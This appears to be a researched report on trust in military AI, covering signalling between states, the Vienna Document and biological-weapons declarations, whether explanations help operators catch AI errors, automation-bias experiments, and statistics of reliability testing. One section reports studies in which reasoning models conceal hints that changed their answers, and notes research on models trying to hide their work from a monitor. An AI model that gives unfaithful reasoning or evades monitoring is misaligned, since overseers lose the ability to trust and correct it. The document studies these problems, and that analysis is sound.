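Suppose a state is either careful and tests its drones properly, or careless and rushes them into service. Either kind gains B if its neighbour believes it is careful. A careful state loses C₁ by sending a certain signal, and a careless state loses C₂. If C₁ < B < C₂, only the careful state has a reason to send the signal, so the neighbour can believe it. If both losses are below B, both kinds of state will send it and the neighbour learns nothing.

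A published AI policy is usually weak evidence that a state is careful, because a careless state can draft one as easily as a careful state can. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the state is careful, and expects 95 per cent of careful states and 90 per cent of careless ones to publish a policy. After reading the policy, the neighbour should raise its estimate only to about 51 per cent (0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45)).

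An observed test is more informative. A careful state gives up some staff time and secrecy, while a careless one must either do the work it hoped to avoid or risk failing in front of foreign officers. Suppose a neighbour starts out 50 per cent confident that a state is careful, and that 60 per cent of careful states and 10 per cent of careless ones would agree to such a test. Agreement then raises the neighbour's confidence to about 86 per cent (0.30 / 0.35). Refusal lowers it to about 31 per cent, even though many careful states would refuse to protect their secrets. The numbers are illustrative, but the difference between the two signals doesn't depend on their exact values.

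The result depends on who chooses the test conditions. If the host chooses, a careless state can fly its drone over clear ground on a fine day, which is little harder than publishing a policy. The state again risks a public failure if the visitors can pick from several kinds of terrain and weather.

A policy can also be easy to issue but politically damaging to break. The political scientist James Fearon called this "tying hands", as opposed to "sinking costs", where the state spends resources at the outset. For example, a government might tell its parliament that no autonomous drone will fly within ten kilometres of the border. The neighbour's radar could detect a breach, and the opposition could punish the government for it. A pledge to use AI responsibly does not bind a government in this way, because no single event would clearly break it. The mechanism is weaker where a government has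 no free press or opposition to fear. Marijan notes that democracies tend to disclose more about defence than authoritarian states, though the quality of what they disclose varies.

Even a convincing signal may not build trust. A neighbouring state that sees a drone navigate well in a test might worry less about an accident but more about an attack, because good navigation also makes the drone a better weapon.

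### Extending the Vienna Document to military AI

Marijan points out in *Trust by Design?* that states have no ready-made model for building trust in military AI. They could adapt the Vienna Document, an existing agreement on military openness among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The current version dates from 2011 and covers tanks, armoured combat vehicles and combat aircraft, among other equipment, but not military uses of AI.

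Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that states apply its methods to AI voluntarily. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, does not expect states to amend the document soon, because Russia's war against Ukraine has destroyed too much trust. The proposal has three main parts:

- Declarations: states already exchange their plans for the size, training and equipment of their forces, along with doctrine and budgets. They would add their spending and research on military AI, the weapons that contain it and any new doctrine for using it. Other states could ask for clarification and discuss the answers at an annual meeting or a seminar on doctrine.
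- Notifications: a state whose forces are involved in a hazardous military incident should already inform the others. Miotto would apply this to incidents such as a drone straying over a border, and have states record the place, the type of system and what happened in a shared repository.
- Observation: a state that deploys a new type of major weapon must already demonstrate it to the other members. It could show how an armoured vehicle plans a route and adjusts it on the move, without handing over the algorithm or the training data.

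Miotto leaves out anything that would expose the software, including system cards, arguing that states won't admit their systems' limitations to adversaries. The OSCE's experience with cyberspace supports this choice. Between 2013 and 2016, its members adopted sixteen voluntary cybersecurity measures, including exchanges on doctrine and reports of vulnerabilities. Research that Miotto cites suggests that even unfriendly states will share their cyber doctrine, but only like-minded states are open to letting others observe their cyber exercises.

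Miotto also argues that if a state puts an AI-guided drone on its border, the neighbour may care more about why the drone is there than about whether its software works. This is persuasive for deliberate deployments but less so for accidents, because how often the drone strays depends largely on the quality of its software.

Declarations of military AI would be harder to interpret than declarations of tanks, which are easy to count. A language model that staff officers use for intelligence summaries may be part of a general computing contract, so two states with the same systems could report very different spending on AI, and each could defend its figure. Declarations of doctrine avoid this problem and may be more useful, since they can describe which decisions a commander leaves to software.

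The existing duty to demonstrate weapons applies to new types, but a software update can add AI to an old tank, so states would have to agree on which updates count. Demonstrations also show little about reliability. A vehicle that completed ten runs without a fault could still have a failure rate of about one in four, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Miotto expects states to take part because they like to show off their advances, even to adversaries. That motive makes demonstrations feasible, but it also means they would mostly advertise capability.

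### The decline of the Vienna Document

The Vienna Document has become much less effective, even for the weapons it covers. Its members have not issued a new version since 2011. They formally discussed military AI at the OSCE between 2019 and 2021, including whether to update the document to cover it. According to Miotto, the two bodies that hosted those talks have not returned to the subject recently.

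The Vienna Document's most serious failure came in February 2022, when Ukraine used the document's risk-reduction procedure to ask Russia to explain the forces gathering near Ukraine's border. Russia did not answer, did not attend the meeting Ukraine then requested, and invaded later that month.

The procedure could not stop a state that had decided on war, and CBMs are not meant to. But Russia's silence was a reason for alarm, because a state on a harmless exercise would have had little to lose by answering. This is an argument for setting up routine declarations on military AI in calm times, because a rival can learn little from a refusal where no habit of answering exists.

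### The record of the biological weapons forms

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans such weapons, has the longest record of routine declarations about a technology with both civilian and military uses. It has no verification system, but its parties agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year. They now do so on standard forms that cover research laboratories, biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories.

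More states now submit annual returns under the Biological Weapons Convention. *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025), a report by a specialist who follows the convention's meetings, lists 106 returns for 2023, the first year above one hundred, and 113 for 2024. By mid-August 2025, 101 states had submitted that year's return. The convention had 189 parties by then, and the 2024 total is about 60 per cent of that number. Almost four decades after the returns began, a large minority of parties still do not submit one in a given year.

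The quality of the returns is a bigger problem. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC Confidence Building Measures*, list doubts about whether they are complete and accurate, and add that few people analyse them. Puscas explains that errors can arise when an official is short of time or two agencies fail to coordinate. Some states report no major change even though their biotechnology industry has advanced greatly. If a return contradicts public information about a country's laboratories, it creates the suspicion that the forms are meant to remove, even when the mistake was innocent.

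Access is also limited. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's official web page for the forms, *CBM Report Submissions*, links to a state's return only if that state has agreed to make it public, so outside scientists cannot check the rest. Marijan cites the researchers Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who warn that transparency depends on people with the motivation and skill to use the information, so an annual form on military AI would also need analysts to study the returns.

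Simpler forms would probably lead more states to file returns, but with less information in each. At the August 2025 meeting, delegates urged states to consider the experience of smaller states. According to CBW Events, they encouraged states to begin with partial returns, as long as full ones remained the aim. An electronic platform has made filing easier since 2018.

Changing the questions on the forms is much harder. The forms have stayed the same since 2011, according to a United Nations transcript of a briefing by the convention's support staff. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that the parties' annual meeting in December 2025 opened and closed on the same day after procedural objections from Russia. A form for military AI from 2011 would predate most image classifiers and all large language models that armed forces now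 use. States would do better to agree on a short form and a fixed date for revising it.

To fill in the BWC forms, a government has to find out what its own laboratories are doing, which is useful even if no rival reads the forms. CBW Events notes that this brings together ministries that rarely talk to each other about the convention. A defence ministry that had to declare its AI systems might discover some it did not know it had. The effect on trust between states is unproven. Most observers agree that the forms are not detailed enough to show whether a state complies with the treaty, and the rising number of returns measures participation rather than trust.

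### Does disclosure help an enemy?

The main objection to disclosure is that it can help an attacker. Marijan accepts that it could show an attacker how to poison a system's data. An enemy could also copy a good design.

A state could disclose its process and keep its parameters secret. For the drone's classifier, the process includes who approves it for use, which tests it must pass, when an update requires a new review and who investigates errors. None of this helps an enemy make a patch that hides a truck from it. The state may even benefit if a rival copies its test procedure, because the rival's drones will be less likely to cross the border by accident.

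However, this reply does not cover performance data such as the classifier's 70 per cent score in snow, which is neither a process nor a parameter. An enemy who knew the score would move vehicles when it snowed. Marijan cites the scholar Jon Lindsay, who argues that adversaries have an incentive to push a conflict into situations an AI system was not trained for. But the commander needs the score to use the drone safely. The best solution is to give it to the commander and to a parliamentary committee in closed session, and to tell other states only the rule that depends on it. For example, a ministry could announce that it grounds the drone in any conditions where its tested accuracy falls below a set level, without listing those conditions.

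Other states would then have to take the ministry's word for it. States can safely publish their procedures partly because these reveal so little, and a careless state can publish the same ones just as easily. To be believed, a careful state would have to add something harder to provide, such as an observed test or a technical means of checking its claims, and give up some secrecy. Giving up secrecy is easier to justify for a drone that patrols a tense border than for a system whose value depends on surprise. Marijan expects many military uses of AI to stay secret and asks only for "translucency" in those that matter most to global security.

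## Do explanations help people overrule military AI when it is wrong?

Explanations that make an AI's advice easy to check help people catch its mistakes. If an explanation only makes the advice more convincing, people accept more of it, including the wrong advice. Few experiments have tested this on soldiers, and none of those put lives at stake.

Suppose a drone's classifier labels a bus as a troop carrier, and an officer sees an explanation of the label. The explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed. A faithful explanation of a wrong label often looks wrong. For example, it might show that the label depended on the trees beside the road. An unfaithful explanation might instead point to the wheels and windows, which would give the officer no reason to object.

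### What each kind of explanation shows

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the label. A simple way to make one is to cover the image patch by patch and record how far the classifier's score falls each time. An officer can see at once if the colour lies on the trees rather than the vehicle. But the map shows only which area mattered, and colour on the roof fits "bus" as well as "troop carrier". Some heat maps also don't depend on what the network has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned numbers in a network with random ones and found that some methods still produced much the same map.

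Feature weights suit systems that work from a list of measurements, such as speed, heat and radio signals. A common method called SHAP divides the credit for a score among the inputs. Suppose a classifier starts with a 20 per cent estimate that a vehicle is military. The estimate is 50 per cent given only a hot engine, 30 per cent given only that the vehicle is in a convoy, and 90 per cent given both. Heat adds 30 points if it is counted first and 60 if it is counted second, so its weight is the average, 45. The convoy adds 10 or 40, so its weight is 25. The two weights add up to the full rise of 70 points, from 20 to 90 per cent.

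Engineers can test whether such weights are faithful. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, did this for software that detects cyberattacks on drones. They took the inputs with the largest weights, replaced them with values drawn from the training data, and measured how far the probability of the original label fell:

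Δₖ = p(x) − average of p(x with its top k inputs replaced)

Here x is the alert and p is the probability the model gives to its original label. They averaged the drop over k = 1 to 5. A large drop means the highlighted inputs strongly affected the output, though it does not show that it was sensible to rely on them.

A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have altered the output, such as "if this vehicle had been travelling alone, the label would have been bus". Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed input. But many different changes may alter the label, and some could never happen. Nguyen and colleagues therefore allowed only values that occurred in the data, and their interface notified users when it had found no valid counterfactual.

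A system can also show the training images most similar to the new one. If the nearest images labelled "troop carrier" all show green buses, the officer has found a likely problem with the training data. The images are a weaker guide to how the system chose its label, because a neural network does not look up old cases when it labels a new one. Which images appear also depends on how the engineers chose to measure similarity.

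Confidence scores do not explain a system's output, but they are useful if they are calibrated, which means that labels scored at 90 per cent are right nine times in ten. A classifier calibrated on clear ground may still be badly overconfident in snow. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, a paper about military coalitions, argues that users need both an explanation and an estimate of uncertainty to learn where they can rely on a system.

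Finally, some models are simple enough to read. A short decision tree, for instance, reaches a label through a few yes-or-no questions. The model is its own explanation, so the explanation is always faithful. Simple models may be less accurate, though. On the drone-attack data, a decision tree was right 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 81.1 per cent for the best of the more complex models. A commander might reasonably give up 3.6 points for rules that an officer can read. But a large tree is hardly readable, and simple models do poorly on images.

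### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a model may have reached its answer in some other way. An officer might still take the written reasoning for the best explanation available, since it is in plain language and seems to show each step.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now well behind the best, but the problem matters for intelligence work. If an officer asks a model to assess a building and adds that the staff already suspect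 a command post, the model may agree because of that remark, yet cite only vehicle movements and antennas in its reasoning.

Two papers from 2026 give further reasons for caution. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* examines differences between a model's reasoning text and its answer. When they differ, an officer who reads only the answer may miss a reason that appears in the text. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* argues that the reasoning happens in the model's internal states, not in the text it writes.

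The percentages are uncertain. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) found that results change with the classifier used to decide whether a piece of reasoning counts as faithful. An average is also of limited use to an officer, who needs to know whether the reasoning behind the recommendation on the screen is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark for judging the faithfulness of individual pieces of reasoning.

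Written reasoning is probably more informative on harder tasks. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when they could not do the task without writing out the steps. This suggests that the text should reveal more when a model pieces together a unit's movements from forty reports than when it labels one truck. A force can also ask the model to cite the reports it used, so that an officer can check whether they support the conclusion. This is worth doing even if the written reasoning does not reflect how the model reached that conclusion.

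### How a better score can hide weaker oversight

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is military, and is right 85 per cent of the time. The operator accepts a share *a* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one, so the pair is right in this share of cases:

0.85*a* + 0.15(1 − *b*)

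The table compares three invented cases.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | AI errors caught | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 60% | 40% | 82.5% |
| Persuasive explanation | 98% | 90% | 10% | 84.8% |
| Explanation that is easy to check | 95% | 30% | 70% | 91.25% |

The persuasive explanation raises the pair's accuracy by 2.3 points, but the operator now catches only one in ten AI errors instead of four in ten. Over a thousand vehicles, the number of AI errors that get past the operator rises from 90 to 135. Accuracy still improves because the AI is usually right, so a small gain in accepting correct advice outweighs a large loss in catching errors. The explanation would therefore look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy.

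An operator who accepted everything without looking would do slightly better still, at 85 per cent. The human check would then add nothing, although officials could truthfully report that a person approved every decision.

Accuracy also gives all mistakes equal weight. Rejecting a correct "military" label may let an enemy truck escape, while accepting a wrong one may kill a busload of civilians. To know whether its oversight works, a force therefore has to measure how often operators reject wrong advice, separately for each kind of error.

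### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help people check

Nguyen and colleagues measured this, and their results resemble the persuasive case in the table. They recruited 57 people with some experience of AI and split them evenly into three groups. Each participant judged the same 20 alerts from the drone-security software, of which 14 were correct and six were wrong. One group saw no explanations. Another had a dashboard with feature weights, counterfactuals and other tools. The third could question a language model that drew on the same evidence.

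Accuracy rose from 62 per cent without explanations to 74 per cent with the dashboard and 71 per cent with the chat. But when the software was wrong, participants who had begun with the right answer kept it 57 per cent of the time without explanations, 29 per cent with the dashboard and 11 per cent with the chat. The explanations did help participants whose first answer was wrong when the software was right. They switched 50 per cent of the time with the dashboard and 48 per cent with the chat, up from 35 per cent without explanations.

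A participant who agreed with every alert would have scored 70 per cent, so the explanations mostly moved people closer to doing that. Participants rated the chat slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90), which suggests that a force choosing a display by asking its users could pick the one that weakens oversight most. The study was small, with six wrong alerts per person, and did not test soldiers in an operation, but the fall from 57 to 11 per cent is large enough to take seriously.

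The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) covers three older experiments, published by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in 2003, that support the same conclusion. In them, 219 university students judged whether a soldier was present in a scene, with help from a simulated decision aid. Students who saw the aid make mistakes came to distrust it, unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation restored their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the aid did not deserve it.

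Other explanations have reduced reliance on wrong advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation traced a path to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so people could spot the mistake without solving the maze. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task alone.

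Military tasks differ in how well an officer can check an AI system's explanation. If a system classifies a vehicle as a missile launcher because of a tube on its roof, an officer with a clear image can look for the tube. If it classifies a man as a fighter because of whom he phones, there may be nothing on the screen that could prove it wrong, so the explanation can persuade the officer but can't help them catch an error.

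Studies of civilian inspection work have had mixed results. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) found that heat maps helped experts inspect images. The experts could look at the coloured area and judge it for themselves. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) found that explanations helped when the AI was right, but did harm or had no effect when it was wrong. Participants showed little sign of overreliance, so explanations do not always have the effect that Nguyen and colleagues observed.

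### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began studying explainable AI before language models became common, in a programme it designed in 2015 and ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues write in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* that the goal was to help users "understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA assumed from the start that the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were also the hardest to explain.

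DARPA's user studies had 12,700 participants, of whom 1,900 took part under supervision, according to DARPA slides published by the National Academies. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. In work on self-driving cars at the University of California, Berkeley, users trusted a system significantly more when they could also give it advice than when it only offered explanations. Neither finding shows that users caught more errors. Gunning and colleagues reported that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, but that the effort of interpreting them could make users perform worse. The programme's record is therefore mixed, and despite the large number of participants, it provides better evidence of what people like than of how they would behave in a command post.

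### Do soldiers trust AI too much?

Much of the debate assumes that soldiers will defer to the machine, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

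*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. The participants were 9,000 civilian adults, a thousand in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In a control condition, they received no advice. The advice was right or wrong at random.

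People with a middling knowledge of AI were the most likely to switch their answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching peaked at 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. But their main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows how much people deferred to AI rather than how often AI caused mistakes.

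Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the AI was right, against 9.0 per cent for civilians. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials and civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

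The authors suggest that military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right compared with the civilians' 52 per cent, so they had good reason to keep their own answers. The adjustment for practice scores may not fully account for this. The civilians had also taken the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

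The study reports that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. It seems to count cadets who already had the right answer, and so had nothing to change, as having rejected the advice. Cadets did 236 × 5 easy trials, and four-ninths of the conditions involved AI advice, which makes about 524 trials with advice. The analysis covers 516 trials, so it seems to include nearly all of them, whether or not the cadet's first answer was right.

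*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested explanations, which neither aircraft experiment did. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the researchers found no automation bias.

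This is the best evidence so far from military personnel, and it counts against the assumption that they approve whatever the machine proposes. But the main result concerns willingness to approve strikes. Explanations that make officers as willing to act on AI as on human intelligence are an improvement only if the AI is as good as the human analysts. The abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), also reports that explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations, which is encouraging but does not show that officers rejected more of the wrong ones.

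Participants in an experiment may also take more care than officers who are tired after months of war. Press reports on Israel's Lavender system described staff approving its recommendations much more hastily, although Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts were probably wrong about this.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had participants choose whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI labels on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes. This result does not extend to scenes where people can't see well, which is where forces mainly want such labels. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal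 purpose, some human control and international oversight. The survey measured attitudes, so it can't show whether the same officers would catch a wrong recommendation.

### The case for testing and training instead

Some military writers think explanation is the wrong priority. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, argues that troops trust equipment that is reliable, easy to use and proven in the field, and that this is arguably the only kind of trust that matters in combat. The article associates explainability with lawyers and compliance officers.

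The arithmetic of the earlier example gives this view some support. If an AI is right 85 per cent of the time and its operator catches 40 per cent of its errors, 9 per cent of all cases end in an uncaught AI error. If better testing raises the AI's accuracy to 95 per cent, the figure falls to 4.5 per cent, even if the operator becomes complacent and catches only 10 per cent of errors.

Consistently accurate AI can make operators complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera which found that people make more automation-bias errors with such systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. Suppose the improved AI meets untested conditions and its accuracy drops to 70 per cent. The complacent operator, who catches 10 per cent of errors, now lets errors through in 27 per cent of cases, while an operator who catches 40 per cent would let them through in 18 per cent.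 The operator has had the least practice at disagreeing with the AI when the test results no longer apply, which is when oversight matters most.

Training could address this. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes that an organisation deliberately put mistakes into an AI's output and see whether its staff notice. In the paper's military example, operators in a command centre are expected to find the mistakes by comparing the AI's analysis with other data. If many of them miss the same kind of mistake, commanders might require a checklist. The example is hypothetical, but the drill measures the share of errors caught, which is the relevant outcome. A force could run it with and without explanations to see whether they help.

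Operators also need to know how well a system has been tested, and they seem to respond to this information. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the advice came from a source described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when the source was described as still undergoing testing. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good calibration, although in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets were reasonable to believe the description, but the result also means that a false claim about testing would mislead them.

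The other argument against relying on explanations is that people may not have time to review them. Shereshevsky gives the example of an AI that generates fifty targets a day, where a human process might find a hundred in a year. If an officer spent twenty minutes on the reasons for each target, one day's targets would take almost 17 hours. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

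More explanation is not always better, even when people have time to read it. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reports that in some studies explanations slowed people down or added to their mental load, especially when they saw several kinds at once. Another review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, found that explanations work better when something specific calls for them, such as low confidence or a high-risk action. That is sensible, but a display that explains only low-confidence outputs would give no explanation when the AI is confidently wrong. It should therefore also explain any strike that could kill civilians, however confident the AI is.

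### Why commanders and investigators still need reasons

A test record describes a system's performance over many cases, while the law of armed conflict applies to each attack. Commanders must do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, and must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A system's 95 per cent accuracy is relevant to these decisions, but does not show what makes this building a target or who else is inside. Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* examines how well existing legal standards fit models that even their designers do not understand, and argues for making explainability a priority again. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, also treat explainability as the starting point for trust. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users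 cannot explain.

Another War on the Rocks article argues that as AI becomes more creative, commanders will find its strategies harder to understand, and that explanation methods will not close the gap. A commander might then face a plan that seems absurd but could be brilliant. It may be reasonable to follow a campaign plan because of the system's record and its performance in war games. That reasoning is much harder to defend for a strike on a particular house, because the commander has to justify the target and cannot do so by citing the system's past success.

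However, the reasons a commander needs are mostly facts about the target: which sensor detected what, when, and whether another source confirms it. A system can show these without explaining its internal computation. Explanations also seem to help with this kind of checking, since the officer can compare the evidence with something outside the model. SHAP weights would add little for most officers and might make a weak case look scientific.

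Investigators have different needs from operators and more time. After a mistaken strike, they can run the same model on the same image, then cover the trees or change other inputs to see when the label changes. They can do this only if the force kept the image and the exact version of the model. Without a record of what the operator saw, they could learn why the model was wrong but not whether the operator had a fair chance to notice.

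Engineers can use the same methods before a system reaches the field. A heat map that repeatedly highlights trees instead of vehicles shows that the model relies on a shortcut, which a good test score would hide. Engineers then have time to retrain the model, and nobody has to overrule it within seconds.

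## How is a military AI system shown to be reliable, before and after it is fielded?

An armed force shows that an AI system is reliable by gathering evidence in stages, starting in the laboratory and continuing for as long as it uses the system. Engineers call this work testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits the job. TEVV can find serious faults and show where a force should not use a system. It can rarely prove the very low failure rates that people expect of weapons, because this takes many trials and conditions in war keep changing.

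The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June order on AI in American defence and intelligence, distinguishes reliability from robustness. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some the system was not intended for. A summer test over clear ground can measure the reliability of the drone's vehicle classifier in those conditions, but provides little evidence of its robustness.

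### From a stated task to a field trial

Testers first need a requirement more specific than "support targeting", so that they can measure whether a system meets it. The drone, for example, might be required to label vehicles as military or civilian from up to 1,500 metres, in daylight and without snow, while mislabelling no more than one civilian vehicle in a thousand. The distance, light and weather conditions define its operating envelope.

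A force has to test the assembled system as well as its parts. Davidovic and Regan, in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, point out that the same recognition algorithm could help steer a tank or pick out targets, and that its output may feed a second algorithm that advises a commander. If three such components are each right 97 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right only about 91 per cent of the time.

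Developers first test an image classifier on held-out data, meaning images they kept out of training. Consecutive frames of a drone video are nearly identical, so if the developers shuffle the frames before dividing them, the same truck will appear in both the training and test sets, and the score will be too high. It's safer to hold out whole flights, places and months. Developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same test also gradually fit it to that test, so an independent team should keep a second test set that the developers never see.

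Simulation comes next because it can cover dangerous or rare situations cheaply. A simulator can produce a thousand snowstorms, or place a school bus beside a missile launcher, but it contains only what its designers thought to include. Testers can check it by recreating some real flights in the simulator and comparing the classifier's scores. If the classifier gets 95 per cent right in simulated snow and 70 per cent in real snow, testers have little reason to trust the simulated results for other weather.

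In field trials, ordinary operators use the system with the displays and time limits they would have in combat. Davidovic and Regan suggest testing with people who have had different kinds of training, since performance depends on how people use the output. The trial should record how many of the system's errors operators catch, for the reasons given in the previous section. A trial with only expert crews from the manufacturer would probably overstate that number.

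### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a system succeeds with probability R each time. The chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is Rⁿ. To show with confidence C that its reliability is at least R, testers need enough trials that a worse system would be unlikely to pass them all. They therefore require Rⁿ to be no more than 1 − C, which gives:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Showing 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 299 failure-free trials after rounding up. The table shows how quickly the number grows.

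| Reliability to be shown | Trials without a failure, at 95% confidence | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 3 days |
| 99% | 299 | 30 days |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 300 days |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | About 8 years |

Showing 99 per cent reliability takes 299 trials if none fail, and 473 if one does. Testers can run 30,000 images through a classifier in minutes, but they cannot carry out that many missile firings.

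The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions of use. Suppose a drone flies ten sorties and labels 30 vehicles correctly on each. Vehicles on the same sortie share the same light, weather and terrain, so the 300 results are not independent. If results within a sortie have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 labels are equivalent to roughly 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.1), or 77 independent trials. They support a claim of about 96 per cent reliability, rather than the 99 per cent that 300 independent trials would support.

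Rare conditions cause a similar problem. If only 15 of 299 successful trials took place in snow, those 15 support only the claim that the system is at least 82 per cent reliable in snow.

Representative trials are especially hard to arrange for war. The enemy changes its vehicles, decoys and tactics, partly in response to the system, and the next war may take place somewhere the force has never flown. Davidovic and Regan argue that each new environment may require new testing, but that it's often hard to say what counts as new. A move from desert to forest clearly does. A forest might also count as new after a month of shelling, but people may not think to consider whether it does.

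Data from a current war can help test whether a system is reliable. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that in August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. Britain could also use some of those data for testing if it kept them out of training. They would be far better for this than images from a training ground, but still a poor guide to how a system would perform in a war at sea or in the Arctic.

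Testers can also search for failures instead of sampling ordinary use. They might show the classifier hundreds of green buses in poor light because they suspect it will mistake them for troop carriers. Such tests find faults more quickly, but the share of buses the classifier mislabels does not give the failure rate in service, where green buses may be rare, so a force needs both kinds of test. Tests in which someone deliberately tries to fool the system are separate from both, because an attacker looks for the one case that fails.

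### Why most alarms can be false

A classifier can do well in tests and still be wrong about most of the objects it flags. Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military targets. The classifier has a sensitivity of 95 per cent, so it flags 95 of the targets and misses five. Its specificity is also 95 per cent, so it correctly dismisses 95 per cent of the 9,900 other objects and wrongly flags the remaining 495.

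| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other objects | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the survey's 590 alarms, or 16 per cent, are correct. This is because the base rate (the share of objects that are targets) is low. On a test set with equal numbers of targets and other objects, 95 per cent of the alarms would have been correct.

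The classifier would need a specificity of about 99 per cent for even half of its alarms to be correct. A second sensor with the same error rates and entirely independent mistakes would confirm 90 of the 95 real targets and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 78 per cent of the confirmed alarms would be correct. In practice, the same object may mislead both sensors. For example, a civilian lorry with a large engine could look military to both a camera and a heat sensor.

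The base rate also determines how much work the system leaves for people. One officer who spent five minutes checking each of the 590 alarms would need about 49 hours. A force that expects careful checks should estimate the number of alarms before it decides how many officers to assign, or the officers will have to hurry.

### When a language model recognises a test

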